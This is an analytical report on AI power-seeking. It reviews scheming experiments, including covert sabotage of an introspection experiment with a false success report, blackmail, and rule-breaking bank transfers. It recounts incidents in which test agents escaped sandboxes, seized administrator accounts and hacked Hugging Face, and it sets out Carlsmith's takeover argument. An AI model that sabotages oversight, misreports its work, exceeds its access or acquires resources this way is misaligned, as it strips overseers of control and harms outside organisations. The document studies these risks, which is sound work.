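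The two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. Giving a model a goal, or putting its values in conflict with people's, had some of the largest effects. Where the effect was clear, bad behaviour nearly always increased. Indicating to the model whether the forbidden action would work had one of the smaller effects. This information corresponds to p, the chance of success, in the rule for when seeking power is worthwhile. If today's models weighed their options as the rule assumes, changing p should have had a larger effect.

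Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models' misbehaviour. They don't know whether the models understood the hints about success, which were subtler than the paragraphs describing threats and conflicts. In the labelling experiment, the prompt stated the consequence plainly, which had a large effect on Claude models. Models may respond to consequences mainly when they are stated explicitly.

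The number of steps a model takes towards the same end can also be a sign of purpose. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, researchers at a fictional AI project planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent running the experiment had objected and lost the argument. In that role, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it reasoned that open resistance would fail, disabled the procedure, reported a successful experiment, and admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in one of 20 runs. The ten other models never did, though most of them sometimes blocked the experiment openly.

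That is more than a single bad act, but it is still a short plan, carried out on a system the agent already controlled, and its aim was to stop one experiment, not to gain power. An agent trying to escape human control would have to pursue the same aim across many tasks and recover from unscripted setbacks. Neither SysAdmin's runs of ten short tasks nor five-minute errands test that.

### Role-play and models that recognise a test

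Bad behaviour is rare enough that researchers often have to search for it. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in the first versions of their scenarios, and changed the scenarios until some appeared. This can lead to a problem they call circular analysis. If a researcher adjusts a scenario that includes a threat of replacement until a model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, the misbehaviour will probably become less common simply because the researcher tuned everything else to the version with the threat. The drop would therefore not show that the model was protecting itself. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

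Another possible explanation is that the models are role-playing, because they have read many stories about rebellious machines and recognise the plot. Google DeepMind studied this by placing its Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that give an agent some incentive to sabotage its work. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) reports misbehaviour in about 2 to 3% of runs. The rate tended to fall close to zero when the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed nudges towards misbehaviour.

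In one of these scenarios, a model summarises a budget spreadsheet that recommends replacing the model. DeepMind's overview of the research, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports that removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. That sentence both gives the model a motive for self-preservation and cues a familiar story, so this result doesn't show which of the two led to the sabotage. Sabotage fell again when the researchers deleted phrases describing the model as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment". Those phrases don't change what the model stands to lose, so their effect looks more like role-play.

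Role-play is only partly reassuring as an explanation for what a model did, because an agent that copies its files while playing a character has still copied them. A commenter on the DeepMind overview argues that if particular phrases can set off bad behaviour so easily, this is itself a form of misalignment, since people won't manage to avoid every such phrase. But a model that is role-playing is less likely to pursue power steadily from one situation to the next, because its behaviour depends on the story it is in.

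Testing models on real work is the best answer to the criticism that test scenarios are contrived. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave three Gemini models coding tasks in software that Google uses for its own safety research. Some of this software monitors models like Gemini, so the tasks gave the models an opportunity to weaken oversight. None did so unprompted. When prompts encouraged the models to be aware of their situation but gave them no hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro schemed, and only with two of the ten wordings.

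The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, carried out secret sabotage in 11 of 20 runs in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues. The contrast suggests that the elaborate history in their scenario, with its overruled objections and restricted posting rights, led to much of the sabotage. The model remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the remark was a weak predictor of secret sabotage.

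A model's recognising a test can bias the results either way. According to DeepMind's overview, Gemini usually behaves better when it suspects a test, but it sometimes decides that the test is of its skill at deception and tries to pass. The evidence that awareness hides bad behaviour is more direct for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's original scenario, but its blackmail rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Low rates of bad behaviour in obviously artificial tests are therefore weak evidence of safety. DeepMind's real coding tasks are better evidence because models rarely suspected a test, but the tasks cover only one company's models and a narrow kind of work.

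### Giving the same model more access

Unlike the experiments described above, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) varied how much access a model had. It tested two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on requests to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules banned both transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. Each model received the same requests and rules with and without a tool for making transfers.

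The researchers tested 50 plain requests and 50 of each of four harder kinds: those that relabelled the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic first, claimed special authority or described an emergency. They blocked forbidden transfers in some runs and let them through in others, for a total of 1,500 cases. The table shows how often each model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when it had the tool.

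| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Relabelled as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did so in 18% of the arithmetic and emergency requests and 2% of those claiming authority, although the paper's abstract says that both models complied perfectly without tools. In one example, a model that the paper doesn't name refused to transfer $2,000 because of the limit when it didn't have the tool. With the tool, it answered the same request by making two transfers of $1,000.

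Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is a main cause of unsafe behaviour. The change for Llama is large enough to take seriously, and it is a reason not to judge an agent by what the same model says in a chat. But a model without the tool couldn't make a forbidden transfer at all, so some of the increase follows from the experiment's design. In effect, the comparison is between what a model says and what it does. Both models are also old and weak by the standards of 2026.

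The experiment doesn't test power-seeking either, because the money went where the user wanted and the model gained nothing by sending it. It does support Stein's point that tools turn a tendency to misbehave into harmful actions. The access argument also claims that more access can give an agent a new reason to seek power. To test that, both groups of agents would need some way to gain power, with better odds or a larger gain for one group. Järviniemi and colleagues came closer to this design when they varied whether a forbidden action would work, and the effect was small.

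## Incidents in which AI agents gained access they were not given

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and they had started with almost no connection to the outside world. Most tests for power-seeking take place in simulated offices and banks, but these agents gained access to a real company's systems.

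### What the agents were meant to reach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent receives a description of a software weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents could run code but had no direct internet connection. They got extra software from a store of packages inside the company. In the *Playbook*'s terms, the store was an affordance with a narrow permission, since the agents were allowed to use it only to install packages.

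### From a note in May to the intrusion in July

The first signs came from ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without the internet. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package store and failed, but it left a file there. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it.

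Other agents found these notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. They posted using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they didn't need to exploit any flaw.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to access the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time, but agents kept using the message board. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package store and created administrator accounts for themselves. A security alert the next day led staff to the evaluation and the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

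The agents' activity overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company rebuilt the store with tighter limits and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, though other staff had connected the board to the evaluation more than a week earlier.

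Between 8 and 13 July, agents got past OpenAI's network restrictions and entered Hugging Face's systems. They ran code in 41 parts of its data-processing system, gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation, which linked that activity to the intrusion the following day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

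On 19 July, the day of the alert, agents also regained administrator access to the package store. They were running on a different internal model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. That week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

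About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit didn't give access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

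Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without doing the task. They didn't submit the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. The agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

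Wijk and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Most had several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
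| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seemed to act mainly to understand the scoring system. OpenAI's own account instead describes agents trying to find the solutions to their tasks. Many agents were already sure that their task had no solution.

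The agents generally recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't. One noted that the attack was outside its task and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, asked for permission on the message board, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that told one.

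The agents put a lot of effort into deceiving software. They often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, and in at least 96 transcripts, an agent faked tool results, always as a small test of the technique. The agents rarely reasoned about how to deceive people, and when they did, their reasoning was weak.

The inquiry was limited to seven questions agreed with OpenAI and six days at the company, spread over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact anything that wasn't already public, though the investigators say they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They took no payment, but Wijk and colleagues disclose that their worry about discouraging other companies from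 inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about editing and redaction.

The investigators also couldn't read all the evidence themselves, because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The figures for motives come from this analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely. The large gap between 97 and 21 probably reflects a real difference, but the exact numbers could easily be wrong. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable, because they come from the records of the message board and the transcripts.

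### Was it power-seeking?

The OpenAI agents' behavior was power-seeking under Carlsmith's definition. They gathered credentials, administrator accounts and the use of other people's computers, which would be useful for a wide range of goals, and their designers had intended none of it. Like the electrical-grid system in his example, which hacks into extra computers, the agents took power to serve a narrow goal, in this case a test score.

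The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* likewise classifies the incident as unauthorised resource acquisition, which it treats as a warning sign for loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a United Nations brief from September 2026, treats the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of capable agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it says that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

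OpenAI explains the incident as reward hacking. In July it described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and going to extremes for a narrow goal. Much of the agents' behaviour fits this explanation. The agent that had organised much of the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's infrastructure might be connected to the programs it was supposed to attack, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. After Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, several of the remaining agents simply noted on the board that access had stopped working, or waited for it to return.

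Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others, ending their runs early or risking a crash to find out how the scoring worked. One that had a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that valued its own survival above everything else would not have done this, but the behavior is compatible with Bostrom's argument. He expects agents to preserve themselves only where surviving helps them achieve their goals, and this agent had concluded that it had little left to achieve by continuing.

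I see no real conflict between the two explanations.

The agents gained access in order to get the test score. OpenAI's explanation counts against the more alarming interpretation that they wanted power over people or planned to keep it permanently. The transcripts that the investigators describe show no sign of an aim beyond the test.

The model behind most of the attack may also have sought access out of habit rather than calculation, because training had taught it to seek more access whenever it got stuck, whether or not that was likely to help. OpenAI reviewed the model's training and found that it had increasingly learned to search its surroundings for tools it wasn't supposed to have. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time and received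 a reward.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help them achieve their goals, which supports this explanation. The explanation also resembles Taylor's argument that models can acquire a tendency to seek power that has little to do with how useful the power is. The investigators couldn't test the explanation by varying what the extra access would achieve, because they had no way to query the research model.

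### Other incidents in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own hacking tests, although it had deliberately given the agents internet access. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 10 of the institute's 122 test runs, which covered seven models, included actions outside the intended scope. Of these 19 actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer software developer to approve malicious code, but the developer refused. Agents also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

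Anthropic's own tests went wrong because of a mistake in the set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, when it was actually online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. These models harmed the security of outsiders, but they hadn't broken out of anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of the company's recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach something outside, though models did exploit sandboxes that staff had set up incorrectly.

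In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and got round the limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and considers them much less serious than its earlier incidents. It withheld many details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

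An agent that gets past a fee or a limit on a tool gains very little power, and one that submits a form may gain none. But in these cases, agents treated a restriction as an obstacle to the task, which is also how the larger incident at OpenAI began.

Ordinary users can run into the same problem. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The user wanted a place in the class but hadn't explicitly approved either action. This is better evidence of careless goal pursuit than of power-seeking, because the assistant overstepped its permission without gaining anything it could use later.

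Nobody knows how common such incidents are. The UN panel points out that no single company or country sees enough of them to spot every pattern, and most known cases are public because a developer or testing body chose to disclose them.

### The dispute over "rogue"

Journalists have often described these agents as "going rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the phrase makes good headlines but treats software as a person and hides more important issues. The article still takes the incidents seriously. It describes, for instance, how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and imitated one of its administrators, and says OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

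Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the word obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

Mitchell is right that the companies chose to build hacking agents, remove their safeguards and leave them running. But the agents' instructions in ExploitGym were to use a specific weakness in a specific program, and their reasoning shows that they understood Hugging Face was off limits. In some of the UK tests, agents also exceeded their instructions when they could have completed the task as intended.

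The computer scientist Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames such incidents on the agents' design. A language model produces text that plausibly fits what came before, and a plausible plan for passing a hacking test may include stealing the answers. Software then carries out the plan and prompts the model for the next step, repeating this for days. He compares this to strapping a garden trimmer to a dog and hoping it will tidy the lawn. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, he would call the owner foolish rather than say the dog had gone rogue. He adds that other powerful systems, such as Tesla's self-driving software and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, never behave like this.

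His examples fit Carlsmith's argument quite well. AlphaFold has no use for a stolen password because it doesn't make plans about the wider world. Unpredictability is a weaker explanation for what happened at OpenAI. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% took part, and nearly all of those sampled were seeking the same information. Some of that agreement came from agents copying one another, but a merely erratic system would not have kept so many working towards one end. OpenAI's failure to act on the signs in May and June supports Newport's charge of negligence, which doesn't depend on whether unpredictability was the cause.

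Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, finds the same incidents more worrying because companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this behaviour and still haven't managed to. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. This is her personal view, not a finding of the inquiry.

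The evidence doesn't support calling these agents "rogue" if the word means that they dropped their tasks to follow a secret agenda. But the argument about power-seeking doesn't depend on such an agenda, because an agent that pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly can have just as much reason to take what it wasn't given.

### What difference access made

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. The incidents differ mainly in what the agents had to begin with.

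| Incident | Access the agents started with | What they gained or did beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A shared package store, with no direct internet | Contact with other agents, the internet, credentials, and administrator access at both companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | The internet, on purpose | False identities, and accounts that later agents could reuse |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | The internet, by mistake | Attacks on outside systems |
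| Anthropic's October cases | Live websites, with some restrictions | Restricted data, commands on a server, and a sensitive form |
| Australian gym | A booking system | Bookings beyond the permitted period, and a change to a waiting list |

If the sandbox in Anthropic's hacking tests had been offline, as Claude had been told it was, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody outside. The UK institute could also have kept its agents offline, but it wanted to measure their full abilities. Live monitoring might have stopped the worst actions sooner. The restrictions in Anthropic's October cases were weaker because they limited one tool while Claude had another way to reach the same page. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

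OpenAI's agents show how hard it is to enforce limits on capable systems. The company tightened the package store on 6 July, and agents regained internet access less than two days later. They set up the new message board using only the permissions needed to install software. A reviewer would probably not have expected a package store to let an agent contact a thousand others, but this contact turned out to be the most valuable thing the agents got from it. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. Keeping each agent's activity in the store separate, or having no shared store, would have made this cooperation much harder.

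The incident also gives some support to the claim that access can change whether an agent seeks power. The experiments with simulated workplaces supported this claim only weakly. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack. After one agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face's systems, the share rose within hours to more than 90%. In the rule for when seeking power is worthwhile, p had gone up, and agents that had been working on other things switched to the attack.

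Agents with impossible tasks could also gain nothing from honest work, so S was close to zero. Those that expected disqualification had little to fear from a failed attempt to gain power, so F was low too. When S and F are both near zero, seeking power is worthwhile at almost any chance of success, provided the agent values what it would gain more than it dislikes the means. This may be why so many of the agents were working on the tasks that no model had solved.

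But this wasn't a controlled experiment. As the attack grew, agents also saw more of their peers join and received more requests to help, and OpenAI had trained the research model to cooperate. Any of these could have led agents to join even if their chances of success had not changed.

Access was also not enough by itself to cause these incidents. When the UK institute gave seven models internet access, five did nothing out of scope. OpenAI later tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and the result concerns a situation the company already knew to look for. If the result holds up, though, much of the danger in July came from giving persistent agents impossible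 tasks without the usual instructions, and the package store gave them a way to act.

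## From unwanted power-seeking to permanent loss of control

The agents that broke into Hugging Face lost access within a week. Many attempts to gain power would probably end similarly, with somebody noticing, shutting the system down and repairing the damage. For humans to lose control permanently, an attempt has to succeed despite everyone's efforts to stop it, and people have to be unable to reverse the result afterward. Carlsmith's 2021 report breaks this process into steps and estimates the probability of each.

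### Six premises and a number

Carlsmith estimates how likely it is that six premises will all be true by 2070. Each estimate is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The 40% for the third premise, for example, is its probability if people can build APS systems and have strong reasons to do so. The first column of numbers gives Carlsmith's estimates, and the other two follow from them by arithmetic.

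| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Final result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power once deployed than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
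| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

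He gives the third and fifth premises the lowest probabilities. On the third, he thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever its input. Building one that behaves well on the inputs it actually receives may be much easier, because developers can train hard against the power-seeking they observe and ordinary testing should expose many problems. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the disempowerment of everyone. But he also thinks a world that had let things get that bad would be in serious trouble.

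The sixth premise looks obvious, but some people expect that sufficiently intelligent machines would come to share the right values and run things well. Carlsmith doubts this. He says that if you program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win. He doesn't claim humans have a deep right to rule over AI systems, and he thinks sharing power with them may eventually be right. But he wants people to make that choice deliberately, not have it forced on them.

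### What would move the number

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the result, to about 2.6%. Only the third and fifth premises have probabilities that can double without going over 100%. Doubling either gives about 10%, and doubling both gives about 21%.

The first premise looks much more likely to be true now than it did in 2021. An APS system needs to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, and AI agents in 2026 are already very good at hacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. That threshold is harder to meet than Carlsmith's, and the date is earlier. If the first two premises are certain and the others keep their 2021 values, the overall probability is 9.9%.

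Greater access to the outside world mainly affects the fourth and fifth premises. It exposes a system to more situations in which seeking power would benefit it, and it lets a successful attempt go further. Carlsmith says that whether a system behaves well in practice depends on its circumstances as well as its objectives and abilities, so access also has some effect on the third premise. The second is also relevant, since the incentives to build these systems are largely the same as the incentives to give them access. Access has little to do with the first or the sixth.

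Suppose, for illustration, that looser access raised the fourth and fifth premises by a quarter each, to about 81% and 50%. The result would rise from 5.1% to 8.0%. If tighter access lowered both by a quarter, the result would fall to 2.9%. Access could therefore change the overall estimate by more than it changes any one step.

### The trouble with long chains

Small errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of the first five is a tenth lower than it should be, the correct answer is 8.7%, not 5.1%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

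The steps aren't independent, as critics often point out, but multiplying their probabilities doesn't require them to be, because each probability already assumes the previous premises are true. However, people find it hard to properly imagine that those premises have come true, so they may treat the steps as less connected than they are.

For example, suppose controlling AI systems is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth premises each have an 80% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Somebody who forgets to update will give each premise the average, 45%, and conclude that there is a 9% chance that all three are true. The correct figure is about 26%, because if the third premise is true, control is probably hard, which makes the next two much more likely.

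The number of steps can also bias the estimate. People hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so a longer list of premises tends to give a lower overall probability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith compressed his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. This isn't much of a check, because he deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent. A shorter list can also make it easier to overlook steps that have to happen.

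Those problems are mostly reasons to think 5% is too low, but Carlsmith also gives reasons to think it is too high. He has a general sense that detailed visions of the future like this one tend to be wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, who are heavily selected for worrying about it. The list of premises is therefore more useful than the overall estimate, because people who disagree can at least say which premise they reject.

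### Obstacles to a takeover

Weak systems tend to fail where people can see them. Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots, and thinks they could lead to product recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans. There are precedents for such restraint. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power, and people have held back from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. In 2021 he expected that early warnings might include systems breaking out of contained environments, accessing resources without permission and manipulating their rewards. OpenAI's agents did the first two in July and tried hard to do something like the third.

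In one political response, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*. A ban is much harder to pass than to introduce, however. The public learned the details of the attack largely because OpenAI chose to share them. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that nothing obliged the company to disclose so much.

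Carlsmith thinks it would be overoptimistic to rely on warnings. Developers might fix the behaviour without fixing its cause. For instance, a system that they penalise for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems can also better predict what people will notice, so incidents could become rarer without the systems becoming any safer. Even an obvious warning may not stop everyone. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

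International rivalry makes it harder to act on a warning. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build superintelligence would push the United States and China to cut corners on safety, and they quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They don't think China is committed to such a race yet, which leaves some room for cooperation.

A system trying to take over would also have to deal with rival AI systems. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think spying would quickly erase any country's lead. Such competition makes it less likely that one system will dominate the world, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a single winner. He says chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. If nearly all the most capable systems sought power and drove most of the economy, humans could lose power even while the systems competed with one another.

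It is unclear whether rival systems would oppose each other or cooperate. The way OpenAI's agents worked together isn't encouraging, but nearly all of them ran on one model that the company had trained to cooperate, so they are weak evidence about systems from different companies with different goals.

AI's dependence on people and factories looks like a stronger barrier, at least for now. AI systems need electricity, repairs, and chips made in factories that cost billions of dollars. Scientific experiments also take time, however clever the scientist is. Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics of rapid change make a similar point, noting that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

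Carlsmith accepts that such constraints matter but sees ways around them. A system could get people to help it by paying, persuading or threatening them, or by making them promises. It could gain a lot of power peacefully by selling things people want. More of the world's factories and laboratories may also run without human workers by the time anyone builds a system capable of using them.

*Loss of control*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one way this might happen. Companies run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI system that is about as capable as a human worker, and all the copies share the same hidden aim. They earn money, do research and help to build robots. The economy now depends on them and would collapse if they were switched off. This scenario avoids the labour problem by assuming that people willingly hand over the work, which they have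 good reason to do if the copies are useful. It also assumes that nobody discovers the hidden aim while this is happening.

Some researchers expect AI to progress so fast that today's limits will hardly matter. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to critics who expect much slower progress, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. If that forecast is right, the barrier could fall quickly. But self-improving software would still have to wait for someone to build the next chip factory, so the physical limits may outlast the others.

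Finally, the defenders will have AI too. Carlsmith stresses that a power-seeking system's success depends on its opposition as well as its own ability. An AI that is excellent at hacking may still fail against the security of its time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a small example of AI helping defenders. The company used AI to analyse the July intrusion in hours instead of days, running it on its own computers after commercial models had blocked its requests.

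This is encouraging, but Hugging Face's defences may not be the main reason the attack ended. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, the day before the company locked out the rest, and nobody knows why.

Defenders also need to be able to trust their own AI. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the AI agents that read the transcripts could have lied or held back, and that the investigators had no protection against this. She says a future group of misaligned agents could tamper with the systems analysing the group so that they left out the most worrying parts. People might not suspect tampering, because AI analysis is often sloppy anyway. Carlsmith adds that if making a system safe also makes it weaker, careful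 defenders will have worse tools than reckless rivals.

### When safety depends on the systems' choices

If these obstacles became weak enough, the world would reach what Carlsmith calls global vulnerability. People's safety would then depend only on AI systems not choosing to seek power and on any remaining efforts to restrict the systems' options.

Such a world could look peaceful for a long time. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term aims may behave well for years after its release because an open attempt to gain power isn't yet worth the risk. That could change if, for instance, other misaligned systems disrupted society so badly that the system no longer benefited from cooperating. In the rule for when seeking power is worthwhile, S would have fallen or p would have risen, while the system's motives stayed the same. Years of good behaviour would therefore be weaker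 evidence of safety than they seem.

People might also be unable to undo what a system had done. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that eliminating them all would require shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Humans might then agree to share power with it, or confine it to some limited domain. He thinks the situation would already be dire, and possibly unstable, since a system with long-term aims would still have reasons to seek more power.

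### What a full scenario has to explain

Descriptions of AI catastrophe often treat extinction, collapse and loss of control as one thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, separates them because they need different evidence:

- **Human extinction** means that everyone is dead.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse** means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
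- **Permanent human disempowerment** means that people may be alive and even prosperous, but have lost any real influence over the future and any realistic way of getting it back.

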